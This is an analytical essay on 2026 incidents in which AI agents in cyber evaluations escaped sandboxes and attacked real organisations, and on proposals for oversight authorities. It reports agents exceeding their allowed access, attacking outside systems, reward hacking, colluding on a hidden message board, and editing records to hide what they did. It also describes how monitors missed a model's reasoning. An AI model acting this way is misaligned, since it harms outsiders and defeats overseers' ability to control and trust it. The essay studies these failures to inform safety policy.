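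After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set out their position at much greater length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They see the incidents mainly as security failures, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They add that controlling more capable agents is still unsolved, that extra money would do more good there than in giving models the right goals, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) also blames human failures. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, she complains that talk of an AI "conspiracy" distracts from OpenAI's inadequate safeguards.

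Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during a model's development or testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. These are large concessions, because the case for isolation is strongest during development and testing.

Their own principles allow a good deal of isolation. In May they gave three signs that a government measure is "extraordinary" and needs special justification: it responds to harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or it bypasses the normal process of making law. An ordinary law requiring secure sandboxes for dangerous tests would show none of these signs, because agents have already escaped from such tests and the law would bind the companies that run them. The normal-technology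 view therefore gives good reason not to rely on isolation alone, but little reason to oppose isolating a model while its developers test it.

### Competition and Sotala's argument

Meta expects Muse eventually to bring in more revenue per user than its existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Those apps earn a few hundred dollars per user a year. Part of the revenue from Muse would come from a fee on sales it helps to complete (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A company that kept its agents offline would give up all of this revenue, and its customers could switch to a rival the same day.

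Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also has a less commercial reason. In an August manifesto, he treated AI safety as a question of how widely people share power, a view that suggests giving everyone a capable agent. Platformer objected that this avoids the question of whether anyone can control the agents. The objection seems right, since sharing power widely doesn't help if the agents don't do what their owners want.

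The AI researcher Kaj Sotala described the competitive pressure years before these products existed. He was responding to a proposal to keep a powerful AI as a simple tool, with no sophisticated understanding of people and no internet access. Sotala agreed that this should contain the AI safely in most cases, but expected "immense incentives" to give it more freedom.

Sotala's examples came from fields where speed matters. Trading programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose money to one that didn't. Some missile defences give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A desperate person, such as someone dying or losing a war, might also free a dangerous AI for even a small chance that it would save them. Sotala concluded that strict isolation would work if everyone adopted it, but that not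 everyone would, so researchers also need safety methods for AI systems that act freely.

Sotala argues that people will not choose isolation, but a case against isolation has to show that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If most drivers will speed unless somebody stops them, that is a reason for speed limits and safer cars, but it doesn't show that speeding is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same prediction as Sotala on the If Anyone Builds It website, and they don't treat it as a reason to connect AI to the internet.

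The prediction does matter to a developer deciding alone, which could lose influence if isolating its models handed the market to a more reckless company. How much influence it would lose depends on what it isolates. Customers would notice at once if Dots went offline, but they may never know whether a model trained on live pages or stored ones. OpenAI released two new models in November, a few weeks after its rule against live access in training, so the rule evidently hasn't stopped it from competing, although much of the work on those models may have come earlier. If the same rule bound every developer, most of this loss would disappear.

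### Whether the evidence carries over to stronger models

The evidence for allowing access comes from models that people were able to catch misbehaving. Kapoor and Narayanan find this encouraging because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, as one would expect if AI improves gradually, with warnings along the way.

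But those warnings may not continue. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that the July agents reasoned in language that people could read, and that future models may not. Investigators would then lose one of their best ways of finding out what an agent was doing. A year without warnings could mean that the models were behaving well, or that they had become better at hiding what they did.

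Gradual progress would not guarantee enough time to react. Kapoor and Narayanan follow AI closely and were still surprised by how fast it improved at cyberattacks. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, accepts that their policies may be right but rejects their reasoning. It argues that gradual effects do not show that a technology will behave like earlier ones.

Ten million Muse accounts are therefore good evidence about Muse but weak evidence about a model that could find unknown flaws in the systems Muse runs on. Developers would have to test the stronger model separately before connecting it, and those tests should begin offline because nobody yet knows what the model will do with a connection.

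## What tests in 2026 showed about keeping models offline

In the summer of 2026, three organisations each found that some models had used an internet connection during cyber evaluations to attack people or computers that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet, but they got onto it. Anthropic believed that its tests had no connection, but some did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access.

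### OpenAI's sealed tests

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. For 198 of the tasks, none of the company's models had produced a correct answer before July. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the experts who built the benchmark thought a few might be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes were not air-gapped, because they could reach the shared package service described earlier.

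The July attack followed two months of warning signs. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. The June alert comes from the company's technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent gets internet access that it should not have |
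| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and others reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board on the rebuilt service and get back online |
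| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its own data.

The modest case for isolation is that it gives developers time to study a model. OpenAI had about seven weeks between the first sighting and the alert that exposed the agents, but made little use of that time. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed. The monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, were not running on these evaluations.

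METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July using records OpenAI supplied. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents communicated through the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

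Within about four hours of setting up the new board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But some had read that ExploitGym's scorer also checked how an agent got its flag, and they expected to fail. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, which included attempts to alter the records of their own actions. In their reasoning, the agents most often explained joining the attack on Hugging Face as a way to learn how the scorer worked. People had at first assumed that they wanted the answers to the test. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their flags, so the attack gained them no extra points.

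The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company.

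OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' prompt, as Forlini points out, so readers cannot tell whether the instructions set any limits on outside targets. The evaluation ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review that protect OpenAI's public products.

Many agents could tell that Hugging Face was real. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to reach its goal. Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as permission. Some agents called the attack unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI published these as examples without counting such cases, so readers can't tell from its account how common refusal was. About 500 of the agents on the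 board did not join the attack, but many of those may have been busy with something else.

### Anthropic's accidental connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs.

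All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but did not specify where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, thought the internet connection was closed. The models had their ordinary safety training but, as usual in these tests, lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models.

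Claude Opus 4.7 caused the worst harm. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs it broke into the real one. It took credentials and reached a database that held several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

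Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious PyPI package mentioned earlier. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, which Anthropic thinks all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that vendor's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

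The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" because this model, the newest of the three, had behaved best.

In September, a longer analysis by Anthropic undercut that optimism. Anthropic replayed the runs from various points and found that the research model usually continued its attack, so the original stop may have been luck. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. None of the four models tried to hide what it had done or to work with other agents, an important difference from the events at OpenAI.

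The replays are most informative about Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% of its actions as taking place on a real system. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. When a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model always gave up its planned upload, although in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

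Anthropic also tried inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since reading it. These exercises ran for 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given once at the start might have little effect by the end. However, Anthropic added its reminders after the model had already gone off course, and an early instruction might have prevented that.

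### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI had seven models try to attack simulated networks, in 122 runs in total. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most that the models could do. It did not tell the models to leave outside people and systems alone, because models with safety training had not clearly needed that instruction before. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits.

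Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to get them to run harmful code.

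AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, although some actions had limited effects there. It admits that in several cases avoiding harm depended on people being alert. One member of the public, for example, was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI also admits that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

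It is harder to tell here than in the other two cases what the agents did when they noticed that their targets were real. AISI describes a mixed picture and cannot say when an agent understood that its actions had real effects. When somebody publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. This suggests that it thought its audience was real, but a model that thought the deception was part of the exercise might do the same.

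Agents in this test could reach the internet without breaking through a barrier, and none tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so the test is weak evidence about whether sandboxes can contain agents. It does provide good evidence against relying on a model's training to keep it within unstated limits.

### How often the models went wrong

Anthropic's July figures give a rate that looks reassuringly small:

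6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500

But developers run these evaluations many thousands of times. If each run had this chance of an incident, independently of all the others, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs would be:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.35, or about 35%

But the runs were not independent. Four of the six used the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared a real company's name, so each of those four contained the same trap. A developer who ran that scenario thousands of times with an open connection could expect many incidents, while one whose connections were all closed might have none. The 35% figure averages over such cases and may not describe any actual developer. Counting the three scenarios instead of the six runs would lower it to about 19%, and the data do not show which count is better.

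The rate also depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident. After finding that set, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cyber evaluations, and found no further cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate, although no model had become safer.

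| Test | What counts as a case | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An agent joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | About 1,200 agents on the message board | About 58% |
| Anthropic, July | A run broke into a real organisation's systems | 6 | 141,006 runs with possible internet access | 0.004% |
| AISI | A run included an unsanctioned action, successful or not | 10 | 122 runs | 8.2% |

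The figures in this table aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that opening a connection on purpose is about 1,900 times as dangerous as leaving one open by accident. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. All of AISI's runs had a live connection, but Anthropic's total doesn't show how many of its runs did. OpenAI's 58% leaves out every agent that never found the message board.

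The models also differed. Mythos 5 went wrong in nine of its 43 AISI runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in one of 35 (3%). Even this comparison is unreliable, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long campaign, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. None of these organisations gave the same models the same tasks under all three conditions, which would be necessary to rank the conditions.

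### Bad operations, bad training or a losing battle

Most people who have tried to explain these incidents accept that several things went wrong. They disagree about which problem matters most, and so about what would prevent another incident.

Many security specialists blame the people who ran the tests. Experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Specialists interviewed for Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were surprised that the labs lacked the controls to detect such behaviour as it happened.

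Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is also scathing about OpenAI's security. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), he complains that the company did nothing about the late-May sighting, and that its response in July was a "band-aid" that left a flaw unpatched weeks after it became public. But Green thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. He reports that in late September OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after catching another agent outside its limits. The company had by then spent two months strengthening its defences, so carelessness alone explains that case less convincingly than the one in July.

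In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had thought the targets were simulated. By the end of August it was describing both kinds of failure. In September it admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, in which they explain away inconvenient evidence, and their recklessness in pursuing a task.

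The change of mind is persuasive because the replays support it and because Anthropic's first explanation was more favorable to its own models. The company still thinks that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The two views are compatible, because keeping the environments offline would have protected the victims but would not have made Mythos 5 less reckless.

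OpenAI puts more of the blame on training. Its investigation found that agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some earned rewards for it, which is reward hacking. One agent, assigned to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw to get at the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents rose during training, and it suspects that this began with legitimate exercises in which agents work together.

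Difficult tasks gave the agents more reason to cheat. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents that drove the incident were also allowed an unusually large amount of reasoning, so they could keep trying long after a person would have given up.

To test the training explanation, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments in which it was possible to cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

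This is the best evidence available on causes, since it compares a model before and after a single change. It shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it produced the incidents at either company. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common over the training runs it examined. But during a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using for faults such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating.

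Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that concentrating on securing the test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. In Cotra's view, if they still have the same motives, they will try as hard as they can to find holes. Cotra wants companies, researchers and governments to develop ways to train models that aren't motivated to cheat, and minimum standards that apply to everyone.

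The OpenAI incident supports Cotra's view. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws and got back online the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. The other two incidents offer less support, because Anthropic's models used basic methods on a connection that was already open, and AISI's agents had permission to be online. The evidence shows that models could defeat a sandbox that depended on a complicated, connected service when nobody was watching thousands of their attempts. It does not show that models can now escape every possible sandbox, since no organisation tested a fully disconnected machine.

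Cotra's argument is stronger as advice about priorities. A developer has to find new holes in the sandbox before each new model does, whereas the sandbox doesn't need to be as strong if the model has no motive to escape. But nobody can yet verify that a model has no such motive, so a developer who neglected the sandbox would be relying on the less certain protection. METR has called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced those motives. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies.

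### Later results

Tests since the summer suggest that newer models are less inclined to break out. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, using an exercise that the model could not solve within its limits. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to say how they would have behaved on the real internet.

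Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic said the incidents had made it less certain.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, released in November, are better still. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company tested its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

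The fall from 39% to 3.1% is evidence that more capable models aren't necessarily more inclined to escape. But Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software flaws. In a test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. So Mythos 5.2 seems less likely to try to escape, but better equipped to succeed if it does. At a rate of 3.1%, 10,000 similar scenarios would still produce about 310 violations.

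Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Part of the improvement could come from the model behaving well when it suspects a test, and researchers cannot tell from a lower score in a test sandbox how much comes from a real loss of interest in getting out.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. When Anthropic ran its new monitors over the summer's transcripts, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

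## The case for an oversight authority over AI research

The organisations whose tests went wrong in the summer of 2026 did not need anyone else's permission to run them. Hugging Face, the companies whose databases Claude entered and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code had no say in the decision. Supporters of an oversight authority see this as a general problem with AI research. A developer keeps most of the gain from a risky experiment while strangers bear most of the possible harm, so one that considers only its own interests will take too many risks.

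Suppose, for example, that running a test early is worth $50 million to a developer and has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the test is a bad idea overall. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is $10 million, and it expects to come out $40 million ahead.

Making the developer pay for all the damage would correct this without advance review, and Kapoor and Narayanan favour holding companies liable for what their agents do. Liability should work fairly well for break-ins like those of July, because rich companies can compensate the victims. It works badly when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, and it doesn't work at all for a catastrophe after which nobody could sue.

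Competition adds to the problem. The economist James Miller expected developers to take more risks as their number grew, because each could reason that if it held back, somebody else would take the risk (cited in Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*).

Supporters also argue that the danger can arise before a model is released. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the July attack, because most of the agents that drove it ran on an unreleased research model. Supporters therefore want outside review of the research itself, which is unusual in computing but routine in medicine and biology.

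### Asilomar and the biosafety rules

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the new organisms could spread outside the laboratory or what they would do there. Researchers met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the meeting.

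The organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should go ahead with suitable safeguards. Researchers should make containment an essential part of designing an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions should be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. The statement described four levels of containment:

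1. **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, and no eating, drinking or smoking.
2. **Low risk:** also no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, and no visitors.
3. **Moderate risk:** also gloves, air pressure that keeps particles inside, and microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
4. **High risk:** also air locks, showers on the way out, and treatment of all escaping air and waste.

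Berg and colleagues expected physical barriers to contribute less to containment than biological ones, such as bacteria unable to survive in nature. Researchers had to test these weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them. Berg and colleagues' statement also listed experiments that nobody should attempt with the containment then available, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

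The statement had no legal force. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Each institution that the guidelines cover has a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, shows how much the level of review varies:

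| Work | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors may need against it | Approval from the local committee and the director of NIH |
| Cloning the genes for very potent toxins | Local approval, with NIH deciding on containment |
| Testing modified microbes in animals at the second containment level or above | Local approval before starting |
| Creating genetically modified rodents at the lowest level | Notice to the committee on starting |
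| Buying genetically modified rodents | Nothing |

NIH has relaxed some of these rules and tightened others. It ended a federal committee's review of individual gene-transfer trials in people because other bodies already oversaw them (NIH, 2019). Biosafety committees must publish the minutes of meetings held since June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), and NIH publishes their members' names.

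A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules on recombinant DNA to biological hazards in general. Approvals would last at most three years, and a national centre would collect reports of accidents and near-misses. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding. The government also uses funding to discourage the most dangerous work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), it barred federal support in July 2026 for certain gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger abilities.

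### Where the comparison with AI holds

The biological model suits AI research in several ways. Most of the work is harmless, a small part might be very dangerous, and nobody can say in advance exactly which part. A sandbox is a physical barrier, and training a model not to break out resembles a biological barrier. The Asilomar advice to test such a barrier before trusting it applies to both fields, but it is much harder to follow with AI models than with bacteria, because a model can behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

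Biosafety committees can also rate a microbe by properties such as its infectious dose and whether a vaccine exists, but developers have no comparable measurements for a model.

Money is a bigger difference. When the Asilomar scientists met, recombinant DNA had no practical applications, so the pause delayed their work but lost them no customers. AI developers have both customers and rivals. NIH also enforces its rules through grants, which the leading AI companies don't need. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) points out that the guidelines bind only institutions that accept NIH grants, leaving much of the private sector with voluntary commitments. The same would be true of AI companies, so a system that copied the committees without the force of law would not bind the most important developers.

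Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will largely keep to such rules even when breaking them would give a competitive edge. But the biologists had written the rules themselves, partly because, as Berg put it in a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The absence of a disaster since then also doesn't prove that the rules prevented one, because the research may have been safer than people feared, a possibility raised in the Asilomar statement. The biological record is therefore good evidence that graded review is workable, but it only weakly supports the claim that such review stops catastrophes.

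### From a public register to a power to stop research

The mildest proposal, from Jordan, is a public register modelled on clinical trial registers, which record where a study takes place, how long it will last and who is paying for it. Nobody has to approve an entry. Developers may worry about trade secrets, as drug companies did, but Jordan thinks the way trial registers dealt with that worry sets a useful precedent.

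Review boards go further because they can reject research proposals. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed that a team of AI experts examine each proposal and decide whether it concerns narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail, or might lead to general AI. Work on general AI would face anything from supervision to funding limits or a complete ban. This test is of little use today because every leading language model would probably fall into the restricted category. In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy had already reported Goertzel and Pitt's objection that no clear line separates the two kinds of AI.

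Jordan's own proposal is closer to a biosafety committee. Each institution would have a board of at least seven members, including an outsider and eventually someone to speak "for" the AI, as vets do for laboratory animals. The board would sort projects into four risk groups, from software that adjusts a game to its player up to superintelligence, and send the riskiest to a federal board. China's 2026 measures on the ethical review of AI similarly require institutional committees and tiered review, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026).

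Boards can also steer research without banning it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, suggest moving funds to safer projects and setting guidelines for publication. They warn that a board must judge the risks correctly, which may be difficult, and that it might never hear of a secret project.

*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, includes licensing among the main policy proposals. Under a licensing scheme for large training runs, a developer would need a regulator's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and the regulator could refuse or attach conditions. Computing power is a convenient trigger because the developer can estimate it before training, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods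 could produce a dangerous model that stays under the limit.

The most powerful body would be a national agency that could stop research. The American judge Richard Posner proposed a law that would send scientific projects in dangerous areas to a federal board on catastrophic risks, which would forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. Jordan doubted that one national body could review every AI project, because there might be too many, and so left most decisions to local boards. Other proposals would use a treaty, because a national agency cannot stop a foreign developer.

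### One test under each design

A developer might want to give an unreleased model live internet access for a cyber evaluation so that the model can download tools, as in AISI's test.

| Design | Does the request trigger a review? | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | No, though the entry might have to mention internet access | The developer | The test goes ahead on the record |
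| Jordan's local board | Yes, but how strict it is depends on the risk group | The company's board, with federal advice on riskier work | Approval, conditions or refusal |
| Yampolskiy and Fox's board | Only if the test counts as a new proposal | AI experts | Anything from supervision to a ban |
| Training licence | Only if the licence has conditions about testing | The regulator, months earlier | The developer meets the conditions or breaks its licence |
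| Posner's federal board | Only if the law lists this kind of research | The board | A ban if the test is an undue risk to human survival |

An authority's power matters little if its trigger for review is too narrow. Posner's board would have the most power but probably wouldn't use it here, because a single test of a 2026 model is unlikely to threaten human survival. None of the summer's incidents came close to doing so. A local board with less power might refuse the same request.

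Jordan's design fits the case best because the level of review depends partly on network access. Demonstrations on systems without a network are exempt, while some systems that can copy or correct themselves need federal advice before going onto a loosely controlled network. But the developer could present its evaluation as an experiment without human participants, which might need only local approval. Jordan's risk groups are also mainly about how AI affects people's judgment and welfare. In a current version, reviewers would have to assess what the model could do to other people's computers.

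A rule from biology could fix oversight designs that review a project only once. The NIH draft requires researchers to get new approval before making any change that might affect the original safety assessment. An AI authority could treat connecting a model to the internet as such a change.

The authority could also borrow a rule from animal research, where scientists must first show there is no alternative to using animals. The developer would similarly have to explain why stored web pages and a private package server weren't enough. Even if the explanation was convincing, the board could require an allowlist, live monitoring and written limits on the model's targets.

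Even so, of the summer's three tests, only AISI's would have reached a board as a request for internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic believed their models were offline, so neither would have asked. To prevent those incidents, an authority would have had to review offline tests too and demand evidence that they were offline. Since AISI is itself a government body, a public authority that ran its own tests would need somebody else to review them.

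### Companies' own safety frameworks

Companies can also write and publish their own rules. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy consisted of "if-then" commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

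Anthropic says the policy led to better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Frameworks like it also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

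- Thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments were acting slowly.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic gave RAND's highest security level, SL5, as an example.

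Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

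Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but the goals are not binding. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, though it said its models at the time did not yet require such review. Some commitments apply only when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

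Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken promise. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. That goes too far, since Anthropic had applied the safeguards its earlier policy required. But the company also said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead. It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it put the company at a disadvantage, and any company can do the same with a rule it wrote itself. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after July show that developers sometimes stop work voluntarily, but both companies paused only after the damage had occurred, and each decided for itself when to resume.

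Anthropic's reasons also support creating an authority, which could bind every developer at once. Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic risks little by saying this while no such body exists. An authority also wouldn't remove the ambiguity about thresholds, because it would have to rely on the same inconclusive tests.

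### Objections to an authority

An authority might end up serving the companies it was supposed to control. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that lobbying strongly affects legislation, and Jordan lists packed committees and capture by powerful interests among the known failures of review boards. Outside members, published minutes and rules against members reviewing their own projects make capture easier to notice, but they don't prevent it.

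If an authority captured by the companies it regulates approved everything, the public would be roughly as safe as under self-regulation, but with a false sense of security. It would be worse if large companies used the authority against small rivals by supporting requirements that only large companies could afford. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which is reasonable as long as their models are also less dangerous.

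Expertise is another difficulty, because law tends to lag behind technology and AI changes quickly. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to measure biological risk, but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A regulator would probably be slower still. It could save time by making developers prove that a test is safe, as OpenAI does with its own researchers under its 30-minute rule, instead of measuring every danger itself. It would still need people who could recognise a bad argument, and many of them work for the developers. AISI's incident shows that expertise isn't enough to prevent mistakes.

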